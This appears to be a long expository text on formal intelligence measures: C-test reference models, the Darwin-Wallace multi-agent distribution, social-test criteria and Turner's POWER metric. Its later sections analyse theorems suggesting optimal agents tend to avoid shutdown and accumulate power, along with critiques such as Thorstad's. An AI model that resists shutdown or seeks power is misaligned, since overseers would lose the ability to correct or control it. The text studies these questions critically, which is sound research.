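The ranking of the twelve models barely changed, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the three versions. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as high as under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker model needs more bits to describe the same items. But the ratio was nearly constant, as it would be if the same lengths were measured in two different units.

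The window beyond GPT-5.6 Sol is much less robust. It shrinks to 9 bits with Phi-4-reasoning and disappears with Qwen3-8B, whose hardest item is far below the point where the curve would fall to one third. All ten items above 190 bits depend on Qwen3-14B alone.

An item's difficulty also varies a great deal with the model used to measure it. The item about tastes has a difficulty of 41.8 bits with Qwen3-14B and 74.9 bits with Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning couldn't certify it. Another item measures 97 bits with Qwen3-14B but only 12 with Phi-4-reasoning, which continued it without any hint. These differences mostly average out when the test ranks models, but they would matter in a test with few items.

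A reference model also has an advantage on its own test, because it certifies only items whose rules it can follow. To look for a further bias, Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 items that both had certified. Each model's own difficulty values predicted its mistakes better than the other model's values did, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other models, both sets of values worked about equally well. These results support leaving the reference model out of the ranking.

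### A prior drawn from human culture

C-test ONE replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with a prior learned from human writing. Hernández-Orallo considers this an advantage because people can then make sense of the difficulties. For example, the days of the week take little information to specify under this prior, as they should in a test for systems that work with people.

The prior favors some cultures, and some kinds of agent, over others. The items are in English, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that Western culture dominates them. Their most common themes are cuisine, farming, sport, law and folklore. An agent that reasoned well but had never heard of umami would fail the item about tastes. Hernández-Orallo treats such knowledge as part of what the test should measure, and suggests using other models for other languages and cultures.

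The stable rankings are encouraging, but all three reference models were trained on large amounts of human text, and two belong to the same family. Their agreement shows that the ranking holds across similar priors, but not that it would hold under BF or a model trained on very different data. Someone could also rig this kind of machine, much as Hibbard did with chess, by training a language model until chess positions have very short descriptions.

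Using Qwen3-14B as the reference model is still much better than using an unspecified universal machine, because anyone can download it, recalculate the difficulties and see how much they change with another model. For comparing today's language models, a prior based on human culture is probably more useful than one based on short BF programs. However, a system's ability score of 140 bits still depends on the choice of Qwen3-14B.

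### From inference to goals

The C-test measures how well a system infers rules. The examinee doesn't act on anything, so it never has to explore, plan or recover from a mistake. In a sequence, the hidden rule is both the task and the solution, so its complexity can serve as a measure of difficulty. In an environment, the task and the solution can differ in complexity, since a simple policy may do well in a complicated world.

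For such cases, Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2015 defining a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that gets an acceptable result, say at least 0.9 on average. The environment made by joining many simple ones would then count as easy if a short program did well in it. The definition also means that an agent whose own program is 80 bits long can't get an acceptable result on any task of difficulty 81 or more, because the agent itself would be a shorter solution. Its results therefore fall to zero at some difficulty, so a tester can add them up over all difficulties without giving the harder ones less weight.

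Giving every difficulty level equal weight is still a choice. A tester who measured difficulty by search time instead of its logarithm would give far more weight to the hardest tasks. Infinitely many tasks can also share the same difficulty, so they can't all have equal weight. Hernández-Orallo weights them by 2^(−K) within each level. The tester then needs a reference machine both to measure the length of policies and to decide which tasks count most at each difficulty.

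## Weighting environments by the other agents in them

Tests weighted by simplicity or difficulty can still leave out other agents. In the trial where people scored no better than Q-learning, the only other agents, Good and Evil, followed fixed routes. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) argues that universal priors generally have this problem. Some computable environments contain other agents, and a few contain intelligent life, but on many reference machines the probability of drawing one is almost zero.

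They don't calculate this probability, but it would be small because writing a capable agent into an environment makes the program much longer, which gives the environment very little weight. The exception would be a short program with simple rules under which life develops by itself. It could have a fair amount of weight, but it might have to run for an extremely long time before anything intelligent appeared.

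Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the omission matters because intelligence evolved among other living things. They cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills. They suggest that using a universal prior might therefore be "like evaluating or defining intelligent agents for Mars". The evolutionary premise is plausible but incomplete. *The cognitive niche* also describes intelligence as an adaptation to a socially interdependent life, but adds that people also used reasoning to build traps and remove poisons from plants.

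Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want a formal rule that produces social environments. They reject building a test world that resembles a human childhood, because it would favour humans and be useless for measuring anything far more capable than them.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Their rule gives a weight to each society, meaning a base environment together with the m agents in it. It works as follows:

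1. All agents have the same possible actions, observations and rewards, with rewards between −1 and 1. They differ only in their policies.
2. A base environment takes every agent's action and returns an observation and a reward to each. Its weight is 2^(−K), measured on one reference machine.
3. Each agent also has a weight of 2^(−K), measured on a second reference machine.
4. The starting weight of a society is the weight of its base environment multiplied by the weights of all its agents.
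5. The society runs. After each step, an agent whose average reward so far is R dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants. A new agent takes its place.
6. After each step there is also a small probability c that a new base environment, drawn by simplicity, replaces the old one. The agents stay.

After i steps, each policy π has some probability q(π) of being in a given place in the society. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i gives a society the weight

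weight of the base environment × q(π₁) × q(π₂) × … × q(π_m).

At degree 0 these are the starting weights. At higher degrees, agents that earn rewards in company become more likely.

This is much simpler than evolution because it has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. Identical bodies matter because many species outnumber humans even though their individual members adapt poorly. If all bodies are the same, survival depends on behaviour.

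### One round with three agents

Suppose a society has two agents and two buttons, and both agents earn 1 if they press the same button and −1 if they don't. The agent Left always presses the left button and has a 1-bit program. Right always presses the right button and has a 2-bit program. The copier presses left first, then repeats the other agent's last press, and also has a 2-bit program. Each pair plays for long enough that the first press hardly matters, and then deaths occur once, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05.

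| Agent | Starting weight | Average reward | Chance of dying | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| Right | 0.250 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.219 |
| Copier | 0.250 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.281 |

Left, for example, earns 1 against another Left or a copier and −1 against Right, for an average of 0.5. In total, 17.5% of the agents die. Their replacements are drawn according to the starting weights, so half are Lefts. The copier gains the most weight, and the weight of this environment with two copiers rises by about 27%, because the copier's weight counts twice.

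Left and Right are mirror images, so neither is a better strategy. Left earns more only because Lefts are more common, and they are more common only because their program is one bit shorter on this reference machine. If replacements come from the current population instead, Right eventually dies out, though Left would die out on a machine that made Right's program shorter. Selection can therefore amplify an arbitrary feature of the reference machine.

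The copier isn't clever in general either. If a new base environment rewarded pressing different buttons, the copier would earn −1 against all three agents. Replacing the environment at random is meant to favour agents that can adapt.

The source of the replacements matters even more for complex agents. Under the 2011 definition, replacements can come from either the starting weights or the evolving distribution. If they come from the starting weights, then with the constants above no agent can become more than 0.55/0.05 = 11 times as common as it was at first, because agents of its kind die at a rate of at least 0.05 and arrive at a rate of at most 0.55 times its starting weight. An agent with a 30-bit program starts at about one in a billion, so it could never get much beyond one in a hundred million. Drawing replacements from the evolving distribution removes this limit. An agent whose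 share grew by an eighth every round, as the copier's did here, would go from one in a billion to half the population in about 170 rounds.

### A universal machine could give the same weights

A tester using this distribution has to choose the number of agents, the degree, the death and replacement rates, the source of new agents and two reference machines. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that these choices give infinitely many definitions of intelligence, and that the definitions become more social as the degree and the number of agents rise. The distribution is also uncomputable, and it would still be intractable if a computable measure such as Kt replaced K.

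They say in a footnote that some universal machine could produce roughly the same weights by itself, if one ignores running time and leaves out some environments without agents. They add that finding this machine would be much like defining the distribution. Realistic weighting is therefore a way of choosing a reference machine for a stated reason, not an alternative to choosing one. Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma supports this, since the environment it favours could be one with many agents.

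Universality is therefore not a reason to favor or reject realistic weights. The argument for them must be that the agents being measured will meet other agents, which is a good argument for a system that will work among people but a poor one for a probe on Mars. The Darwin-Wallace distribution is also realistic only in that it includes other agents. In its environments, all creatures have the same body and the laws of nature change from one step to the next, neither of which is true on Earth.

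### Filling the next test with agents from the last one

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a practical version that doesn't require running this process literally. A tester puts a first group of agents of unknown ability into a multi-agent environment and records their average rewards. The tester then keeps mostly the best, removes mostly the worst and adds some new agents for the next round. Existing AI systems can join at any stage. As in the Turing test, the examinee has to deal with other intelligent agents, but this one doesn't need human language and could continue beyond human ability.

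An intelligent agent might do badly in an early round, for example because its skills are useless among simple agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply that selection is probabilistic and that the tester can reintroduce the agent later. Reintroduction helps only if the tester actually does it, which is easier with a list of known systems than with random draws from an infinite set.

### Experiments with competition and cooperation

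Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report experiments from 2012 that placed several agents in a test designed for one. They used 100 environments like those in the trial with people, each with nine cells. Good and Evil leave rewards that halve at every step and disappear when an agent takes them.

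Three of the six agents learned, using Q-learning and two variants of it, SARSA and QV-learning. The other three had fixed rules. An oracle knew where Good would go next, a follower moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and a random agent moved randomly.

When each agent was alone, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5 and the random agent averaged 0. The learners needed 10,000 steps to get close to the follower's average. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then put several agents in the same environment. In the competitive version, agents in the same cell split its reward. In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all agents' rewards.

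| Agents present | Learners when competing | Learners when cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| All six | About as bad as the random agent | No better |
| Three learners and the random agent | Below 0.02 after 10,000 steps | Worse than when competing |
| Three learners only, 100,000 steps | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning around 0.1 | Slightly better overall, with SARSA gaining most |

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the learners' collapse to the size of their tables. Each additional agent can multiply the number of arrangements the tables have to cover by nine, so five additional agents can multiply it by 59,049. Cooperation also makes learning harder, because a learner that receives the average reward can't easily tell whether its own move was good. The oracle didn't cause the collapse, because the follower still did well beside it and picked up almost all the reward that the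 oracle lost.

In a final experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents competed against a team of two SARSA agents. The teams did about equally well, but in each team one agent averaged around 0.13 and the other close to 0. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had sorted each team's results into better and worse before averaging them, which produces some gap even between identical agents, so the difference may not reflect a division of labour.

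Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that even dull agents make an environment much harder, so the Darwin-Wallace distribution might become demanding after a single generation. The experiments show that the difficulty of an environment depends on who else is in it. They are weaker evidence about social intelligence, since a random agent has no plans to anticipate and the learners mostly failed because they couldn't handle more objects. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had also tuned the learners' settings on the single-agent version. They guess that people would cope where the learners failed, but didn't test any.

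Adding agents also removes the fixed baseline. A random agent no longer averages 0, because better agents take most of the positive rewards and leave the negative ones. In *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a random agent averaged about −0.08 over 500 steps alongside a more capable agent that averaged about 0.69.

### What makes a game a social test?

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make an environment social. Two agents could each solve a separate maze and receive the average of their results. Each agent's reward would then depend on the other's result, but neither could affect what the other did. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use this example in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2018, text dated 2014) to explain why they need explicit criteria.

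They first define social intelligence as an average with three sets of weights:

score = Σ w(environment) × Σ w(role) × Σ w(line-up) × average reward.

A role is a place in the game, such as predator or prey, and a line-up is a choice of agents for all the other places. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) separates the weights on roles and line-ups from the probabilities with which a tester samples exercises. An exercise can have a high weight, meaning it is important, but a low chance of being sampled, or the reverse.

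The criteria then ask how a game behaves with a given set of other agents:

- **Dependence:** whether an agent's actions and rewards change when the other agents change.
- **Anticipation:** whether an agent does better with a partner or opponent it can predict than with a random one.
- **Discrimination and grading:** whether different agents get different scores, and whether any three can be put in a consistent order.
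- **Practical use:** whether rewards are bounded, roles are interchangeable, and results are reliable and quick to obtain.
- **Validity:** whether the game requires social intelligence in general and as little else as possible.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo applied these criteria to five games and found none of them valid. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. A player that chooses at random gets the same average score against any opponent, however intelligent. The prisoner's dilemma did better on most practical criteria, but it has no teams and is too narrow. In a pursuit game on a small grid, three predators that coordinate well always catch the prey, so the game can't distinguish agents above that level. They judged Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, to have a similar limit. Robot football has a wide range of difficulty, but it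 also tests whether an agent understands how a ball moves.

In any of the five games, dependence on the other agents falls to zero if all the available opponents and teammates behave identically, because changing the line-up then has no effect. In some games, a good choice of agents can greatly increase dependence. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a suitable set of opponents makes every examinee's average reward change whenever the opponent changes. The weights on line-ups can therefore determine whether a game measures anything social, even if the rules stay the same.

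### Opponents whose ability nobody knows

The difficulty of a game depends on how capable the opponents are, but measuring their capability requires another game against opponents who also need measuring. The Darwin-Wallace distribution avoids this circularity by starting with agents weighted only by program length, so no one needs to measure their capability first. Each population's results then determine the next population.

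This recursion makes the definition complete, but the scale depends on the first population. In the button example, that population determined whether Left or Right survived. The order of the agents may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If the first population is mostly Bs, A looks best and fills the next round, where C looks best. In such a game, agents of a higher degree aren't necessarily more capable.

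A simpler option is to give up the absolute scale and score agents by how they do against each other, as chess ratings do. The scores then depend explicitly on which agents took part. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest such comparisons as an alternative to testing agents one at a time. In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander argues that the underlying problem affects many kinds of ability besides social intelligence, and proposes test environments that can simulate the agent they are testing.

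Barack and Jaegle (2022) would question whether an absolute scale exists. In *Extended Intelligence*, they argue that intelligence belongs to an agent and its context together, because an agent's performance in one context generally doesn't carry over to another. The context includes the other agents, so if this is right, a high score among table-based learners is poor evidence of how well an agent would do among people.

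## POWER, a score for situations

If performance depends so much on context, it makes sense to measure the context too. Situation scores measure it by assuming that the agent always acts as well as possible. The best known is POWER, from a paper that Turner and colleagues posted in 2019, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 and revised until 2023. The capitals distinguish it from power in the everyday sense.

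Turner and colleagues start from a view they find among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals. Turner adds in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that money would help much less if one lived alone near Alpha Centauri.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Only the reward function varies, so POWER has a separate goal distribution, unlike universal intelligence.

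### From average optimal value to POWER

The average optimal value, the obvious candidate for a situation score, has two problems. First, it includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. In the earlier example with the hall, corridor and garden, the corridor has an average optimal value of 0.45 and the garden 0.5, with equal weights on the two goals and γ = 0.9. Both lead to the same future, in which the agent is in the garden forever. The garden scores higher only because one of the goals rewards already being there.

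The second problem is scale, since a total that isn't multiplied by 1 − γ grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues fix both problems:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (highest total reward from s − reward for s itself).

The total here is the plain discounted sum. Once the current reward is removed, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front turns the weighted sum into a weighted average, so POWER is between 0 and 1 if all rewards are. Equivalently, POWER is the average value the agent could get if counting started at the next step. The corridor and the garden now both score 0.5, and the hall scores 0.95.

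### Three states under uniform rewards

Turner and colleagues often use a distribution that draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each complete set of draws is one goal. They compare three kinds of state:

| State | What the agent can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay forever | 1/2 |
| Partial choice | Stay, or visit a second state that sends it straight back | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
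| Free choice | Stay, or move to a second state and stay there | 2/3 |

In the dead end, the agent gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. With a free choice, it gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

With a partial choice, the agent stays if its current state has the higher reward. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent does best by alternating between the two. Either way, it earns the higher reward at odd-numbered steps and the current state's reward at even-numbered steps. The total weights of the odd and even steps are in the ratio 1 to γ, which gives the formula in the table. The score is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

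The same reasoning covers a state that leads in one step to any of n permanent outcomes. The agent picks the outcome with the highest reward. All n rewards are below a number x with probability xⁿ, so the highest exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. The average highest reward is the area under this curve between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). In Turner's blog post, someone who can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend therefore has a POWER of 3/4.

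Each extra outcome adds less to the score, from 1/6 for the second to 1/110 for the tenth. A dead end, where the agent controls nothing, still scores 1/2 because a random goal is half satisfied on average whatever happens, so a POWER of 1/2 doesn't mean half of full control.

### Limits, reversible moves and time

POWER can't exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward in any state. A state's POWER reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay wherever it goes. With ten states whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit is 10/11.

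Turner and colleagues also prove that reversible moves change POWER only a little when γ is close to 1. Suppose the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards are between 0 and 1. The two states' POWER then differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and then follow the best plan, losing only one step. If the trip takes k steps, the same argument gives a bound of 1 − γᵏ. For a far-sighted agent, a single move can therefore cause a large loss of POWER only if it is impossible or very slow to undo.

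The ranking of two states can depend on γ. In Turner's example, two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The roommate choosing the shop gains POWER when γ is low, and the other gains it when γ is high. The ranking also changes with γ if one state offers an immediate choice between two permanent outcomes and another offers a choice among three, one step later. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, so the second is higher once γ passes 2/3. Turner and colleagues consider this use of γ an advantage over empowerment, an information-based measure that needs a fixed number of steps.

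### Agents that can't find the best policy

A measure that assumes optimal behaviour can overstate an agent's power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. Their alternative measure uses the best policy the agent knows about for each goal instead of the optimal one.

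One example is an environment where the number of actions is a one followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that tries random actions will soon learn to reach three of the five outcomes, but it will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

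With uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is higher on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). The agent that knows only three outcomes scores 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so the ranking reverses. If the agent is very far-sighted, its score at the start is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it knows three outcomes, and 5/6 when it knows all five.

This version is more realistic, but the score now depends on the agent as well as the situation, so two agents in the same state can have different scores. It also needs much more information, because someone has to specify what the agent would do for every goal. If an agent behaves identically for every goal, every state scores 1/2 under independent uniform rewards, just as all agent scores were equal in the no-free-lunch argument.

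### How the ranking depends on the goals

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". Suppose the distribution puts all its weight on one goal, which gives a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else. The dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and a free choice between two other states has a POWER of 0.

Much less weight on this goal is enough to reverse the ranking. If the goal has weight w and the uniform distribution has the remaining 1 − w, the dead end scores (1 + w)/2 and the free choice scores 2(1 − w)/3, so the dead end scores higher when w is above 1/7.

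One could avoid this by requiring the distribution to treat all outcomes alike. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows why that isn't enough. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the rest. In the other, it can make any one outcome more likely than the others. With four permanent outcomes, the agent in the second situation can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The definition then gives these scores:

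| Goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one random outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Hard to please: one random outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

None of these distributions favours any particular outcome. But an agent that is easy to please mostly needs to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please needs a good chance of getting the best one. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can reliably predict which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know something about how its goals arise.

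Some comparisons hold under every distribution. If one state offers every future that another offers, its POWER is at least as high, since adding options can't make the best one worse. A state that reaches the upper limit also scores at least as high as any other. But as Tarsney notes, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Turner and colleagues therefore also look for rankings that meet a weaker requirement, holding for most rearrangements of the rewards.

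### What counts as one state?

When each state has an independent reward, POWER also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. If state A leads to either of two permanent outcomes and state B to any of three, their POWER is 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. If we then describe one of A's outcomes as three separate states that the agent can choose among, A leads to four outcomes and its POWER rises to 4/5, above B's, although the world hasn't changed.

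If one of the three new states is picked at random instead, A's score falls to 23/36, or about 0.64. It stays at 2/3 only if the three states always have the same reward, but then the rewards are no longer independent. Choosing how to describe the states is therefore choosing part of the goal distribution.

Daniel Filan raised a practical version of this problem in an interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP (2021). In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the game-over screen shows the final position of the board. An agent that stays alive can choose among thousands of endings, while one that dies immediately gets only one. But if every game ends with the same screen, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward doesn't generally do better by staying alive. Turner accepted this. He also agreed with Filan that such agents are a bad model of how smart agents would behave,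 and suggested using agents that discount the future slightly.

In another post, *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student recording every action on a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different histories never lead to the same state. The environment becomes an endlessly branching tree, and every state has the same POWER. Turner once agreed that the choice of what to include in the state was subjective, but now argues that the agent's design settles it. For example, the inputs to a program that plays Pac-Man either distinguish between several game-over screens or don't. Turner calls the claim that one such screen is really "5 googolplex" states "both falsifiable and false".

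This is a good answer for a system that already exists. But the system's designers had to choose its inputs, and if one input is a camera, two views of the same room could count as different states because one pixel differs. The answer also doesn't help much in comparing the situations of two people or two companies, since nobody designed their inputs.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses POWER's dependence on states to criticise arguments that AI agents will avoid being shut down. These arguments often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each could be something harmless, such as counting sheep. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent can also stay in the same state, a Dreamland of 99 states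 has a POWER of 0.99, compared with 1/2 for the single shutdown state.

Thorstad gives two responses. If agents would prefer Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by offering it to them. If agents would see all its states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The second response seems more plausible, because few goals people would give an AI system depend on which sheep it counts next.

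### Who could choose the distribution?

Turner's first post describes POWER as a measure from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function. For a given list of states, the uniform distribution seems to fit this description because it has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it assumes as little as possible about the rewards within their range. The example of A and B shows that this holds only relative to that list.

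Tarsney thinks that ignorance about an agent's goals justifies only three assumptions. The distribution should treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of possible goals, and give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Infinitely many distributions satisfy these conditions. Some are arbitrarily close to the easy-to-please or hard-to-please goals in the table, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a ranking.

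The distribution could instead represent beliefs about which goals an agent is likely to have, which is how Turner and colleagues introduce it. For an AI system, the evidence would include who designed it and how they trained it. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we can't infer which goals are likely from a model that assumes almost nothing about designers. Such a model describes what might happen if designers used no judgement, but we want to know what will happen given the choices they actually make.

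Thorstad illustrates this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder, with even lower values, most ways of rearranging the values among the four options would favour a crime. But the extra options hardly make this person more likely to commit one.

This is a strong objection to using POWER as a forecast, but it doesn't affect its use as a description. If a situation allows an average of 0.75 on goals drawn in a specified way, that is true whatever goals anyone has. It supports a prediction only if real goals arise in a similar way, and Tarsney warns against assuming this on the basis of the proofs. Turner's view of the first post has changed too. In a note added in May 2023, he calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue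 the goals people intend. One reason he gives is that the post has an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

Even with the right distribution, the state with the higher POWER may not be the one most agents would choose. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a very far-sighted agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. The first gives access to three permanent outcomes, and the second leads more directly to two of them. With uniform rewards, the second move is better for two thirds of goals. The first still has the higher average because it gains a lot on the remaining third and only slightly delays the others.

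## Conclusions meant to hold for most goals

As the last section showed, a dead end can have more POWER than a free choice between two states if the distribution gives enough weight to a goal that rewards only the dead end. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every distribution that results from changing which states get which rewards.

Suppose the special goal has a weight of 1/2, and independent uniform rewards have the other half. The special goal could reward any one of the three states:

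| State that the special goal rewards | POWER of the dead end | POWER of the free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| First state of the free choice | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Second state of the free choice | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The dead end scores higher in one case out of three. Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of count comes out the same way for any distribution with bounded rewards, if one situation offers more than the other in a precise sense.

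### Orbits and "for most"

A permutation moves rewards between states without changing the rewards themselves. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, and the three distributions in the table form one such orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. A goal that gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order has six versions:

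| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is the best outcome in two versions and a fruit is best in four. These counts would be the same for any three different numbers, so they don't depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

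Turner and colleagues say that one quantity is at least as high as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first quantity strictly higher as make it strictly lower. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it ignores ties and allows an even split. In many of their theorems, they also prove that the reverse statement is false. This guarantees that more members make the first quantity higher than make it lower in at least one orbit, but not in all of them. For example, a goal that gives every state the same reward has an orbit with only one member, which is a tie.

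An orbit also has a single member when the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, because rearranging them among the states leaves the distribution unchanged. This case is more useful, since any conclusion that holds for most distributions in every orbit must hold for this one, at least as a tie.

### Why more options win the count

In the proof, an option is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. State B contains a copy of state A's options if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option at A into an option at B.

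Write V_A(R) for the optimal value at A under reward function R, and suppose that R favours A. Let R′ be the reward function we get by exchanging the rewards within each swapped pair. Then

V_B(R′) ≥ V_A(R) > V_B(R) ≥ V_A(R′).

The first inequality holds because B has a copy of A's best option, and this copy has the same value under R′ as the original has under R. The second is the assumption that R favours A. The third holds because the copies at B have the same values under R as A's options have under R′, and B may also have better options. So R′ favours B.

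For example, suppose A leads to one permanent outcome with a reward of 0.9, and B offers a choice between outcomes with rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping the 0.9 and 0.2 gives B a best reward of 0.9 and leaves A with 0.2. The chain is then 0.9 ≥ 0.9 > 0.6 ≥ 0.2.

Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can't have the same partner. Every member of an orbit that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so at most half of the orbit favours A. The same inequalities hold when we average over a distribution, which gives the result for POWER. Leaving out the reward for the current state makes no difference, because the swap also exchanges A and B themselves.

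### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Turner and colleagues use a small environment to show what this means for an agent's choices. At a junction, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down permanently. It can never return to the junction. Each room has two states where the agent can spend its time. In the right room, it can stay in either state. In the left room, it can stay in only one, and the other leads straight back to that one.

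The right room contains a copy of the left room's options plus one more. Going right therefore leads to at least as much POWER as going left for most distributions, and is at least as likely to be optimal, whatever the discount factor. The POWER result requires that the agent can't return to the junction after going left, and the optimality result requires that the agent can reach the rooms only by going left or right from the junction. Turner and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning applies to a robot in a room with a vase, since breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options.

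The required symmetry is hard to satisfy because the copy has to match the timing of every visit. A room with more outcomes may not qualify if it is one step further away.

Timing doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. A long-run outcome is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Given two sets of these outcomes, such agents tend to end up in the larger set if it contains a copy of the smaller one and the agent's other possible long-run outcomes involve no state that appears in either set.

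These agents therefore tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle elsewhere. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room usually wouldn't end up idling in the exact centre, although it might pass through. An agent can't pass through shutdown, because it can't leave afterwards, so agents that tend to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown completely.

This result covers optimal agents in fully observable environments with finitely many states. It treats shutdown as one final state among several possible endings, an assumption that Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They state that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

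### Majorities are harder to combine than averages

A score ranks all situations in a single order, but comparing them two at a time by which scores higher under most distributions may not produce such an order. Turner and colleagues warn that the distributions under which shutdown scores below the left room need not be the ones under which the left room scores below the right room.

Two comparisons can each hold for most goals even when most goals don't satisfy both. Suppose situation X leads to one permanent outcome, Y to a choice of two others and Z to a choice of three others, and the six outcomes have different rewards. Of the 720 ways to assign the rewards, 480 make Y better than X and 432 make Z better than Y, but only 240, one third of the total, do both.

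A state can also have more POWER on average even though moving there is worse for most goals. In the example at the end of the last section, moving to the state with more POWER was a detour for two thirds of goals. Averaging over permutations doesn't remove this problem. That state has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions, but moving there isn't optimal for most of them. With independent uniform rewards, the orbit contains only one distribution, and under it the detour isn't optimal for most goals.

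Seeking POWER and acting optimally go together more reliably when two paths have no long-run outcomes in common. If one path's set of outcomes then contains a copy of the other's, that path tends to offer more POWER and to be the better choice for agents that care about average reward. The detour example doesn't meet the first condition because its two routes share some outcomes.

### Agents that make worse decisions

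Real agents rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument works without optimal behaviour, provided that one can redirect the agent's decision procedure by changing its parameters, such as the values of the outcomes.

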